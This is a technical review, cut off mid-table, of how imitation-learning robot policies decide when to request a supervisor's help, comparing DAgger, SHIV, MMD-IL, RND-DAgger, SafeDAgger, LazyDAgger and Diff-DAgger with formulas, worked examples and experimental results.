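# When a Learned Policy Should Ask Its Supervisor for Help: Measures of Risk Compared

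## When a learned policy should ask for help: the problem and its terms

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as camera images to steering angles. Engineers increasingly learn these rules from data instead of writing them by hand. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, and a training procedure fits a policy that reproduces the person's choices. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Either way, the policy will sooner or later reach a situation it cannot handle. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) gives ordinary examples from current robot policies: a missed grasp, a dropped object, a misaligned insertion. Often a supervisor could correct the problem. The supervisor is usually a person, though in many experiments it is a program or a stronger model. No supervisor can watch every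 step of every robot, so the system needs a way to decide when to ask for help, and researchers disagree about what it should measure to do so.

A car can learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. The driver also never has to recover from a drift, so the recordings don't show how to do it. The learned policy copies the driver well, though not perfectly. On some bend it steers a little wide, and the next image shows the lane from slightly too far right. The recordings hold few images like that one, so the next steering error is likely to be bigger. A few seconds later the car is heading for a kerb at an angle that never appeared in training. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, uses much the same case to explain covariate shift, the difference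 between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches by its own actions. A state is the situation of the agent and its surroundings at one moment.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for how a learned policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the task lasts T steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the supervisor visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy may get every remaining step wrong. It has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected total is at most T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that means up to 10 expected mistakes,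 compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later states.

Later theory has found both better and worse worst cases, depending on the conditions. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain imitation can need a number of demonstrations that does not grow with the length of the task. Their result requires a particular training loss, a limit on the total penalty in a run, and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps. Under those conditions, even methods that question the supervisor along the way have no better worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Steering angles and joint movements are continuous, so this second result is probably more relevant to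 robots, although the same paper finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states avoid the problem.

### Labelling the states the policy visits

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), on which most of the later work builds. It runs in a loop:

1. Train a first policy on the supervisor's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record every state it visits.
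3. Have the supervisor label each of those states with the action the policy should have taken.
4. Add the new labels to the old data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

In the simplest version, the policy stays in control throughout step 2, even if it drifts towards the kerb. The supervisor's answers about those states then provide the examples of recovery that the demonstrations lacked.

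Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After fifteen rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labels each, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. Its supervisor, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when right up against one.

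The strength of DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the supervisor can recover from a wrong action. The learned policy's extra cost, compared with the supervisor's, is at most about uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the supervisor takes over straight afterwards. If the supervisor could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

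DAgger can outperform training on the supervisor's own runs even when both methods use the same number of labels. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. In their task, a robot arm pushes objects aside to free a target for grasping, while the arm blocks part of the camera's view. The supervisor is a program that knows where every object is. The team trained one policy on 26,373 labels from runs that the program controlled, and another on the same number from runs that the learner controlled, with the same amount of training. On 511 simulated test scenes, the first policy succeeded 66.7% of the time and the second 87.8%.

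With 111,555 labels, more than four times as many, the policy that learned only from the program's runs reached 78.8%. Extra labels therefore help, but less than labels from states the learner actually reached, since a quarter as many of those gave a better result. DAgger reached 90.7% with the same 111,555 labels. Most of its gain came in the first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. The next two rounds used about 54,000 more labels and added less than four points.

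### What help costs

A program supplied the labels in that experiment, but in the kart game a human expert had to provide them. Fifteen rounds of 1,000 steering labels came to about 15,000 for a single track. Many of the later labels must have been nearly redundant, since the kart almost never fell off after the fifth round.

Time spent answering is only part of the bill. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, draw attention to the context switch, the handover of control between policy and supervisor. A supervisor who gets a request has to drop other work, perhaps walk over to the robot, and work out what is going on before doing anything useful. A follow-up by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, puts the total burden on the supervisor as

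B = C(L + I)

Here C is the expected number of switches from policy to supervisor in one run of the task. L is the delay from handing control to the supervisor and back. I is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes per intervention. The unit of time is the duration of one action.

Suppose each handover takes 15 units, so that L is 30. A supervisor who steps in 10 times for 2 actions each has a burden of 10 × (30 + 2) = 320. One who steps in twice for 10 actions each has a burden of 2 × (30 + 10) = 80. Both perform 20 actions, so the difference comes entirely from the interruptions. If L were zero, both burdens would be 20, and a rule that asked for help often and briefly would burden the supervisor no more than one that asked rarely and at length.

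The formula treats L as a constant, which is reasonable for one person and one robot but can fail for a fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. The company's driverless cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. Each request was small, but so many arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then gave its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which suggests that it thought many of the checks were unnecessary.

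### Three kinds of request

A request occurs when the system asks the supervisor for a label, an answer or a takeover. Papers often use "query" for all three, which hides the differences between them.

DAgger asks the supervisor for labels after a run is over, so they can't change that run and serve only to train the next policy. This is convenient when the supervisor is a program, but people find it hard. Laskey had 10 students teach a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. After 20 shared demonstrations, each student gave 40 more by steering the arm with a game controller, and also labelled 40 of the robot's own runs from video. Policies trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with the video labels about 40%. Laskey then asked five of the students to label recordings of their own steering, and the labels matched the steering poorly,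 with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. People who are steering see the effect of each movement and correct for it, which they can't do when labelling a video. This was a small pilot, but it limits the retrieval result above, because labels from visited states are worth more only if the supervisor can give them accurately.

A takeover during training avoids that difficulty because the supervisor takes control, and the supervisor's actions become training data. In human-gated methods, the supervisor decides when to take over and so has to watch all the time. In robot-gated methods, the system decides when to ask the supervisor to take over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats each of these routes as a trade-off between coverage, safety and the expert's effort.

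A deployed system asks for help first of all to get through a present difficulty, and it need not hand over control to do so. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents answer specific questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software may use or reject the answer. Timing matters more in deployment than in training. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that get stuck while navigating. Asking too often adds to the operator's work, and asking late may lead to a failure that can't be recovered from.

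A good time for one kind of request can be a bad time for another. When a car is sliding towards the kerb and nobody can stop it, asking for help is useless, but a label for that state may still help train the next policy.

### Request rules, misses and false alarms

A request rule combines a risk score for the current state with a threshold above which the system asks for help. A state is risky if the policy would probably do badly acting alone. A miss occurs when the system does not ask in a risky state, and a false alarm occurs when it asks in a state the policy would have handled well. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only a better score can reduce both.

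Simple accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rule works. If 10 of 100 runs fail, a rule that never asks for help is 90% accurate but misses every failure. Li and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs in which the rule asked and the share of successful runs in which it did not. A rule that never asks scores 50%. Balanced accuracy ignores when in a run the rule asks, so a rule could get a perfect score by asking just after the robot had dropped the glass. Li and colleagues therefore also record how early in a failed run the rule asked.

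False alarms are also hard to identify, because once the supervisor has taken over, nobody can see what the policy would have done. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring rules on runs that the policy controlled alone from start to finish. A company with cars on the road cannot easily do the same.

### Two sources of uncertainty

It also matters why a policy is unsure. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would remove it. The car near the kerb is unsure for this reason, and a few hundred labelled images of kerbs would show it what to do. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation, such as a driver who may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, and more data of the same sort would not remove it. Laskey notes that even with enough data, the supervisor's labels can be inconsistent or noisy, so that a policy fitted to them still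 makes large errors.

The usual advice to ask only about epistemic uncertainty is mostly right for training, because a label cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. It can mislead in deployment, where the supervisor may know something the policy cannot observe. In the retrieval task, the arm hides objects from the camera, and Boyalakuntla and colleagues point out that two different arrangements can look identical to the learner but require different pushes. More labels for that view would not tell the learner which arrangement it faces, but a supervisor who can see the whole tray could.

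### Five views of what makes a state risky

Nobody can observe directly that a policy is about to fail, so every rule relies on something it can measure or estimate. The main proposals are these:

- Ask where the training data are sparse or where the policy fitted them badly, as Laskey's algorithm SHIV does.
- Ask where the policy's action would probably be far from the supervisor's, a distance that goes by the name of action discrepancy or surrogate loss.
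- Ask where several models, trained for the same task, disagree about what to do.
- Ask where the policy will probably fail at the task, which ThriftyDAgger estimates alongside a measure of novelty, meaning how far a state lies from the training states.
- Ask before a mistake that nobody could undo.

These conditions often occur together. The car at the kerb is in an unfamiliar place, is steering differently from a careful driver, and may be about to crash. In more ordinary cases, one condition can occur without the others. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a gripper crossing open air, which can stray far from the supervisor's path without harm, while the same deviation during a grasp would lose the object. They also mention placing something on a crowded shelf, which leaves very little room for error even if the robot has seen that shelf many times in training.

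## Asking where training data are sparse or were fitted badly

Laskey argues that measuring a policy's confidence is a bad way to find out where it needs help when the policy learns from its own runs. Suppose a policy chooses between steering left and steering right. Training then amounts to drawing a line through the space of possible states, with the "left" examples on one side and the "right" examples on the other. A common measure of confidence is a state's distance from that line, so the system asks for help in states close to it. But a state can be far from both the line and every training example. The policy counts as confident there, although the supervisor has never shown it what to do anywhere nearby.

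Confidence measures suit problems where new cases resemble the training cases. DAgger doesn't meet that condition, because the policy is retrained each round and then reaches somewhat different states. Laskey therefore judges risk from the data rather than the model's confidence. A state counts as risky if few training states lie near it, since the policy may then mispredict the supervisor's action. It also counts as risky if the policy still mispredicts the action at nearby training states after training on them.

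### Kernel density and MMD-IL

A simple way to measure how sparse the data are around a state is a kernel density estimate. It places a bump on every training state and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new state. The bumps usually have the Gaussian shape

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two states, and σ, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bump. A true density also needs a constant factor in front, but that doesn't affect which states score higher.

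For example, a state might be a single number, such as a car's position across the road, with training states at 0, 1 and 2 and a bandwidth of 1. At state 1, the three bumps have heights of 0.607, 1 and 0.607, so the score, their average, is 0.738. States 0 and 2 each score 0.581. If the system asks for help whenever a score falls below 0.581, the lowest training score, it lets the policy act at 1 but asks at 2.5, which scores 0.417, and at 5, which scores 0.004.

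The bandwidth strongly affects where the system asks for help. State 0.5 lies between two training states and scores 0.697, so the system doesn't ask there. With a bandwidth of 0.25, the bumps are so narrow that state 0.5 scores only 0.090, compared with about 0.333 for the training states, and the system would ask at 0.5 too.

Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, built a request rule on a score of this kind and called the method MMD-IL. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two sets of data are. Here one set is just the current state s, and the other is a dataset D of n earlier states:

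MMD(s, D) = √[ k(s, s) − (2/n) Σ k(s, s′) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(s′, s″) ]

The sums run over the states in D. With Gaussian bumps, k(s, s) is always 1, and the last term doesn't depend on s. Only the middle term, which is twice the density score, changes from state to state, so for a single dataset MMD is high exactly where density is low. In the example, MMD is 0.40 at state 1, 0.89 at state 2.5 and 1.27 at state 5.

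MMD-IL keeps every policy it has trained, each with its own dataset. Each step of a run then goes like this:

1. Compute the MMD between the current state and each dataset, and select the policy whose dataset is closest.
2. If that smallest MMD is no more than a threshold α, carry out the selected policy's action.
3. If it is above α, ask the supervisor for an action and compare it with the policy's.
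4. If the two actions differ by more than a second threshold, γ, carry out the supervisor's action and store it. Otherwise carry out the policy's action and discard the label.

After the run, a new policy trains on the stored labels alone. The threshold α sets how often the supervisor has to answer, and γ sets how large a disagreement must be before the answer has any effect. Kim and Pineau also prove a guarantee like DAgger's, in which errors grow only in proportion to task length. They assume that the supervisor's interventions fade away during training and that the latest policy is the best so far.

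They tested MMD-IL on a simulated car that had to speed up from 2 to 7 metres per second and hold that speed, and a program served as the supervisor. MMD-IL came close to the supervisor's performance after one round and about 200 labels. DAgger needed eight rounds and at least 800 labels to become nearly competitive.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from asking at the right moments, because MMD-IL had two advantages over DAgger that could each have helped even with a poor rule for when to ask. First, its supervisor could correct the car on the spot, whereas DAgger let the car reach speeds above 16 metres per second and collected labels for states that a competent driver would never see. Second, MMD-IL divided the task among several policies, each a decision tree, and did better with trees of depth three than DAgger did with a single tree of depth seven.

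In a second experiment, a robotic wheelchair had to drive about 13 metres past three obstacles. It managed this by itself after three rounds of MMD-IL, compared with seven of DAgger. But Kim and Pineau set α to 0 for safety, so the supervisor had to supply an action at every step. The MMD score only determined which policy to follow, so the result provides no evidence about when to ask. The experiment does support takeovers as a way of collecting labels. During the DAgger runs, the human operator couldn't easily judge how sharply to turn because the chair didn't respond to the controls, and the final policy wiggled along the track.

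### Why density estimates need so much data

To estimate the density at a state, one needs enough training states close to it. A line cut into ten segments has ten places to fill. A square cut the same way has 100 cells and a cube has 1,000, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *The curse of dimensionality*, from a set of statistics notes, works out what this does to kernel density estimates. For a reasonably smooth density, and leaving constants aside, the accuracy that 100 points give in one dimension takes

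n = 100^((4 + d)/5)

points in d dimensions. That is 631 points in three dimensions and 63,096 in eight. The wheelchair's state had 21 numbers even without moving pedestrians, and for 21 dimensions the formula gives ten billion.

The problem is usually less severe with real data, which don't spread evenly through the space. Neighbouring pixels in a picture of a road, for example, tend to brighten and darken together. But a camera image can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so the problem has to shrink a lot before it is manageable. MMD-IL also has to compare the current state with every state it has stored, so each check gets slower as the data grow.

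Measuring only the distance to the nearest training state takes less computation, but Laskey objects that it uses too little of the data. A few outliers lying close together would make the states around them look familiar, even if they were far from the rest of the data.

### Drawing a boundary with a one-class SVM

A request rule only has to test whether a state lies inside the region that the training data occupy, which doesn't require estimating the density everywhere. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which estimates such a region directly. The user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a simple region such that a new point from the same source falls outside it with probability at most ν.

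In effect, the method sends each state x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals k(x, x′). It then looks for a flat boundary that separates the training points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and ρ sets its offset. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which training point i falls on the wrong side. A larger ν makes slack cheaper, so the boundary leaves more training points outside. Nobody has to compute φ, because the solution takes the form

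g(x) = sign( Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ )

The score is again a sum of bumps, but the optimisation now chooses a weight αᵢ for each bump (unrelated to MMD-IL's threshold α). The offset ρ is the cut-off, so g(x) is 1 inside the region and −1 outside.

As ν approaches 1, all the weights become equal and the score turns back into a kernel density estimate. The example with states 0, 1 and 2 used equal weights and a cut-off picked by hand. If ν is 0.1 instead, the optimisation gives states 0 and 2 a weight of one half each, gives state 1 a weight of zero, and sets the cut-off at 0.568. State 1 scores 0.607, state 2.5 scores 0.463 and state 5 scores 0.006, so the system asks at 2.5 and 5, as before. The training states with nonzero weight are called support vectors. Here they are states 0 and 2, at the edges of the data, and they are enough to define the region.

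### How SHIV cuts out badly fitted regions

A boundary around the data deals only with sparseness. A policy can also get states wrong where training data are plentiful, perhaps because the supervisor's labels conflict. Laskey's algorithm SHIV (Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention) therefore sorts the training states by how well the policy fits them after each round of training. For each training state xᵢ with the supervisor's action uᵢ, it computes the loss l(π(xᵢ), uᵢ), which measures how far the policy's action is from the supervisor's. States with a loss of at most ε go into the well-fitted set Dₛ, and the rest go into the badly fitted set Dᵣ. When the actions are discrete, such as left, straight and right, ε is 0, so any wrong choice counts as a bad fit. The user has to choose ε for continuous actions.

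SHIV then fits a one-class SVM to each set, which gives the decision functions gₛ and gᵣ. The final rule is:

- If gₛ(x) = 1 and gᵣ(x) = −1, the state is safe and the system doesn't ask.
- Otherwise, the state is risky and the system asks.

A safe state must therefore lie inside the region of well-fitted data and outside the region of badly fitted data. Laskey describes this as carving holes in the safe set. Suppose the training data in the example also include states 1.4 and 1.6, and the policy gets both wrong. With equal weights and the same way of picking the cut-off, the hole runs from 1.4 to 1.6. A new state at 1.5 scores 0.697 on the well-fitted data, above the cut-off of 0.581, but the system asks because the state falls in the hole. State 1 lies outside the hole and is still safe.

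Laskey's settings for ν favour asking for help. Setting ν to 0.1 for gₛ allows up to about a tenth of the well-fitted states to fall outside the safe region, and setting it to 0.001 for gᵣ makes the holes cover nearly all the badly fitted states.

The rest of the loop follows DAgger, except that the supervisor labels only the risky states. SHIV adds the new labels to the training data and retrains the policy and both SVMs. Unlike MMD-IL, SHIV produces a single policy, and its supervisor never takes control. Laskey prefers avoiding takeovers because they would change which states the policy visits and would require the supervisor to be available during the run. The drawback is that a request for help can't prevent a crash.

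Whether it helps to ask about states the policy fits badly depends on why the fit is bad. If the policy has seen too few examples of a sharp bend, for instance, more labels should help. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, they won't, and SHIV may keep asking about the same states round after round.

### What SHIV saved

Laskey first compared SHIV with DAgger in a driving simulator. A car had to follow randomly generated polygonal tracks, and the policy received 27,926 numbers extracted from an overhead image. The supervisor was a program that planned only a limited distance ahead, and it crashed an average of 5.4 times per lap. It drove two laps of each track to provide the first training data. Over six rounds on each of 40 tracks, SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to perform about as well as the supervisor.

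In the other comparison, a simulated arm with a 22-number state had to reach through clutter and grasp an object without knocking others off a table. A person provided the labels with a game controller. SHIV needed 64% fewer labels, averaged over eight trials. The test was small, and the target's starting position varied little, with a standard deviation of only 3% of the table's width. Laskey also set ε to the median training error, which puts about half the training states in the badly fitted set. Many of the requests may therefore have come from states near badly fitted ones rather than from unfamiliar ones. Laskey also tried SHIV on physical surgical needle insertion, with a 16-number state, and reported a reduction in labels of up to 70% across the experiments.

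These savings are relative to DAgger, which asks about every state. Many of DAgger's labels are redundant, so even a rule that skipped states at random might have avoided a good share of them. Laskey compared several selection rules on the driving task, and SHIV overlooked the fewest risky states, which is better evidence that it picks the right states.

SHIV's savings also depend on the bandwidth. Laskey ran the driving task at six values:

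| Bandwidth σ | Crashes | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 |

With a bandwidth of 1, the system asks almost everywhere, much like DAgger. A bandwidth of 200 cuts the labels by 63% and adds only 0.3 crashes. Results hardly change between 150 and 250, so the bandwidth doesn't have to be exact. At 350, the system makes only 521 requests and the car crashes more than twice as often as at 200, because the bumps are so wide that unfamiliar states seem close to the training data. This is especially dangerous where the right action changes sharply over a short distance.

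Someone who chose a bandwidth of 350 would see very few requests and might take that as a good sign. Laskey avoided this problem with a grid search, which ran SHIV for three rounds at different bandwidths and compared the losses. These trial runs also need labels, which are easy to get when the supervisor is a program. If the supervisor is a person, the extra labeling could offset some of the work that SHIV later saves.

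Computing time also limits SHIV, because it refits its one-class SVMs after every round. The time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of training states in the worst case and closer to the square in practice, so ten times the data usually takes about a hundred times as long. This is manageable with the few thousand labels in the driving task, but it would be a serious problem with millions.

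### Measuring novelty with a neural network

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty with two neural networks instead. Random network distillation (RND) comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers developed it to help agents find new states to explore. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states in the training data. The novelty score is the predictor's squared error:

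m(s) = ‖f_target(s) − f_predictor(s)‖²

The target's output is unrelated to driving or grasping, so the predictor can learn it only from examples. Its error should therefore be small near the training states and larger elsewhere. A check takes one pass through each network, however large the training set is. But RND has no equivalent of the one-class SVM's ν, and it doesn't guarantee a large error in every unfamiliar state, since the predictor might happen to guess well there.

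RND-DAgger uses this score to decide when to hand control to the expert during training. The policy acts until the score rises above a threshold λ, then the expert takes over and the system stores the expert's actions as training data. A round ends when the expert has supplied a fixed number of actions. The policy and the predictor then train on all the data collected so far, so the states the expert has just demonstrated should no longer look new.

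Biré and colleagues set λ to the average score on the training data multiplied by a constant. They tried constants from 1 to 4 in a racing game, a maze and a simulated running robot, and 2 worked best in all three. In the racing game they also fed the networks the previous ten frames, because a car close to a wall may be fine but probably isn't if it has been heading for the wall for several frames.

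The expert hands back control only after the score has stayed below λ for W steps in a row, a condition that Biré and colleagues call the minimum expert time. Suppose λ is 0.04 and W is 5. The car hits a wall, the score jumps to 0.09, and the expert takes over. As the car turns away, the score falls to 0.03, then rises briefly to 0.05 at a corner before settling at 0.02. Without the minimum expert time, the policy would get control back at 0.03 and lose it again at 0.05. Instead, the count restarts after the corner, and the expert keeps control until the car has been in familiar states for five steps in a row.

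On the running robot, a version without the minimum expert time made 1,985 handovers, compared with 708 for the full method, with similar rewards. Since each round ends after a fixed number of expert actions, the expert supplied about as many actions either way. Under the burden formula B = C(L + I), the full method's burden is lower because the handover delay L occurs less often.

Biré and colleagues base RND-DAgger on novelty rather than a comparison of actions because people are inconsistent. A driver may take the same bend differently on two laps, and a rule that compares actions could count this as the policy's mistake. In their tests, RND-DAgger performed about as well as the alternatives or better, usually with fewer handovers. But it needs an expert who can take control immediately, which Biré and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible or dangerous in a complex real-time task.

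RND-DAgger assumes that the policy needs help only in unfamiliar states, and it has no equivalent of SHIV's holes for badly fitted data. If a robot has seen a crowded shelf many times and still knocks things over, its novelty score will probably stay low and the system won't ask for help. The robot might also ask for help needlessly. For example, a television showing random pictures would keep producing images the predictor had never learned, so a robot in front of it might ask repeatedly even though the pictures had no bearing on its task. Biré and colleagues name this as a problem for future work with camera images. Their tests described each state with 18 to 137 numbers, mostly positions, speeds and distances to obstacles.

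## Asking where the policy would probably act differently from the supervisor

SHIV uses both novelty and the policy's past errors. Another approach ignores novelty. If help is worth having when the policy is about to do something the supervisor wouldn't do, the system should estimate the action discrepancy, which is the distance between the policy's action and the supervisor's in the same state. But the system has only the policy's action, and getting the supervisor's would mean making the request it is trying to decide whether to make. It therefore needs a way to predict the discrepancy without asking the supervisor.

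### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second model to do this and called the method SafeDAgger. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as *DISEIL* (2026) does. The discrepancy, which Zhang and Cho call the deviation, is

ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and π*(s) is the supervisor's. Their policy steers a simulated car from camera images, with steering angles between −1 and 1, and the deviation ignores braking. A state counts as safe if the deviation is no more than a threshold τ of 0.0025, which allows a steering error of 0.05. For a policy trained only on demonstrations, 77.7% of the training examples were safe by this standard.

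The second model is a classifier that outputs a probability c that a state is safe. Its training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−(1/N) Σ [ yₙ log cₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − cₙ) ]

where yₙ is 1 if the nth example is safe and 0 if it isn't. A safe example adds 0.105 to the sum if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if the classifier gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

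A policy usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so a classifier that saw only those examples would probably underestimate the policy's errors. Zhang and Cho therefore have the supervisor drive some extra laps for the classifier alone. The method then runs as follows:

1. Train the policy on the supervisor's demonstrations, and train the classifier on the demonstrations and the extra laps.
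2. Let the policy drive while the classifier rates the state safe, and let the supervisor drive otherwise.
3. Keep only the states that the classifier rated unsafe, with the supervisor's actions as labels, and add them to the policy's training data.
4. Retrain the policy on its enlarged dataset and the classifier on that dataset plus the extra laps, then go back to step 2.

Zhang and Cho trained on seven tracks and tested on three others, with and without traffic. The first policy, trained only on demonstrations, couldn't drive well alone. With the classifier deciding when the supervisor should take over, the car completed every test lap. The supervisor drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

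DAgger improved more slowly than SafeDAgger, although both policies trained on the same number of new examples (30,000 in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third). Zhang and Cho picked DAgger's examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round, so this tests selection more fairly than comparing SafeDAgger with a method that labels every state. The comparison still doesn't isolate the classifier's contribution, because SafeDAgger's supervisor also took control of the car and so changed which states it reached.

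Step 3 has a weakness. When the classifier flags a state that the policy would have handled well, comparing the policy's action with the supervisor's reveals the false alarm, and retraining can correct it. When the classifier wrongly passes a state as safe, nobody compares the two actions, so the miss never enters the training data.

*RadGrad* (Budnarain, Ferreira Pinto Junior and Kogan, 2019) tested SafeDAgger on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). It also tested a rule that asked for help at random on 30% of steps. The shortfall is how much less reward the final policy earned than the supervisor did.

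| Method | Reacher: labels | Reacher: shortfall | Hopper: labels | Hopper: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 1,424 | 1.67 | 60,094 | 3,547 |
| Random requests | 1,343 | 0.56 | 24,025 | 1,892 |
| DAgger | 3,750 | 0.41 | 42,682 | 1,890 |
| Plain imitation | 3,750 | 0.77 | 140,164 | 3,679 |

Random requests beat SafeDAgger on both robots, and on Hopper they used less than half the labels. Budnarain and colleagues also tried a version of SafeDAgger that made extra requests where the classifier's output was very sensitive to small changes in the state or action. Its shortfall on Hopper was 3,626. When they flipped a coin at each step to choose between this rule and random requests, the shortfall fell to 606, the smallest of any method. That would make sense if the classifier's misses were the problem, since random requests sometimes land on states it wrongly passes. But Budnarain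 and colleagues trained only one agent per method, so luck may explain some of these differences.

### LazyDAgger and when to hand control back

SafeDAgger also uses the classifier to decide when a takeover should end. The classifier may end a takeover too early by wrongly predicting that the policy is ready. It is also unnecessary for this decision, because the system can compare the policy's actions directly with the supervisor's during a takeover.

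LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, asks for help in the same way as SafeDAgger but changes how takeovers end. While the supervisor is in control, the system computes the true discrepancy between the supervisor's action and the one the policy proposes. It returns control to the policy only when the discrepancy falls below a second threshold, lower than the one for a risky state. With thresholds of 0.10 and 0.02, for example, a discrepancy of 0.05 would neither make a state risky nor end a takeover. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that each takeover covers more states.

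On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger, and its policies performed as well or better. Its supervisor takeovers were longer, which sometimes meant more supervisor actions overall. On the robot with the 46% reduction, LazyDAgger lowered the supervisor's total burden only if each switch took more time than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues then had a physical robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person available to help. They trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and ran it ten times under each rule, without further training. The policy never succeeded alone, but it succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. LazyDAgger's rule led to fewer switches than SafeDAgger's (21 versus 53) but more actions by the person (43 versus 34). The policy ran out of moves in five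 of SafeDAgger's eight failures, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to takeovers that ended too soon.

A stricter condition for handing back control can keep the supervisor in control for too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that LazyDAgger kept the operator in control during recoveries because the operator's actions still differed a lot from the policy's. RND-DAgger avoids this by handing back control when the states are familiar, rather than when the actions match. In tests by Biré and colleagues, it switched control less often than LazyDAgger in the racing game and about as often in the maze and on the running robot.

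### Diff-DAgger and the policy's own training loss

Action discrepancy is an especially unreliable measure of risk when a task has several good solutions. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can go around a circle in either direction. The policy and the supervisor may choose opposite directions where the routes divide, and both may be right.

Their method is for diffusion policies, which start from random noise and turn it into a sequence of actions by removing the noise in small steps. During training, the procedure adds noise to the supervisor's actions, and the network learns to recover what was added. The training loss measures how badly it does this. Diff-DAgger applies the same test to the policy's own choice:

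1. The policy generates a sequence of actions for the current state.
2. The system makes 512 copies of the sequence, each with different noise, and averages the network's loss over them.
3. If the average exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on the training data, the step counts as a violation. One task used the 90th percentile.
4. After one or two violations in a row, depending on the task, the system asks the supervisor to take over.

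The loss should be low if the supervisor acted similarly in similar states. It should be low for either direction around the circle, because both appear in the training data. The score therefore measures discrepancy indirectly, by whether an action looks like something the supervisor might do rather than by predicting one particular action.

Lee and colleagues tested whether requests predicted failure by letting policies run alone for 100 simulated attempts at each task. They compared Diff-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger and with EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several policies disagree. Their figures give these balanced accuracies, where a rule that never asks scores 50%:

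| Task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 82.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Pushing, one supervisor | 87.5% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| Pushing, two supervisors | 76.0% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Plugging in a charger | 75.0% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

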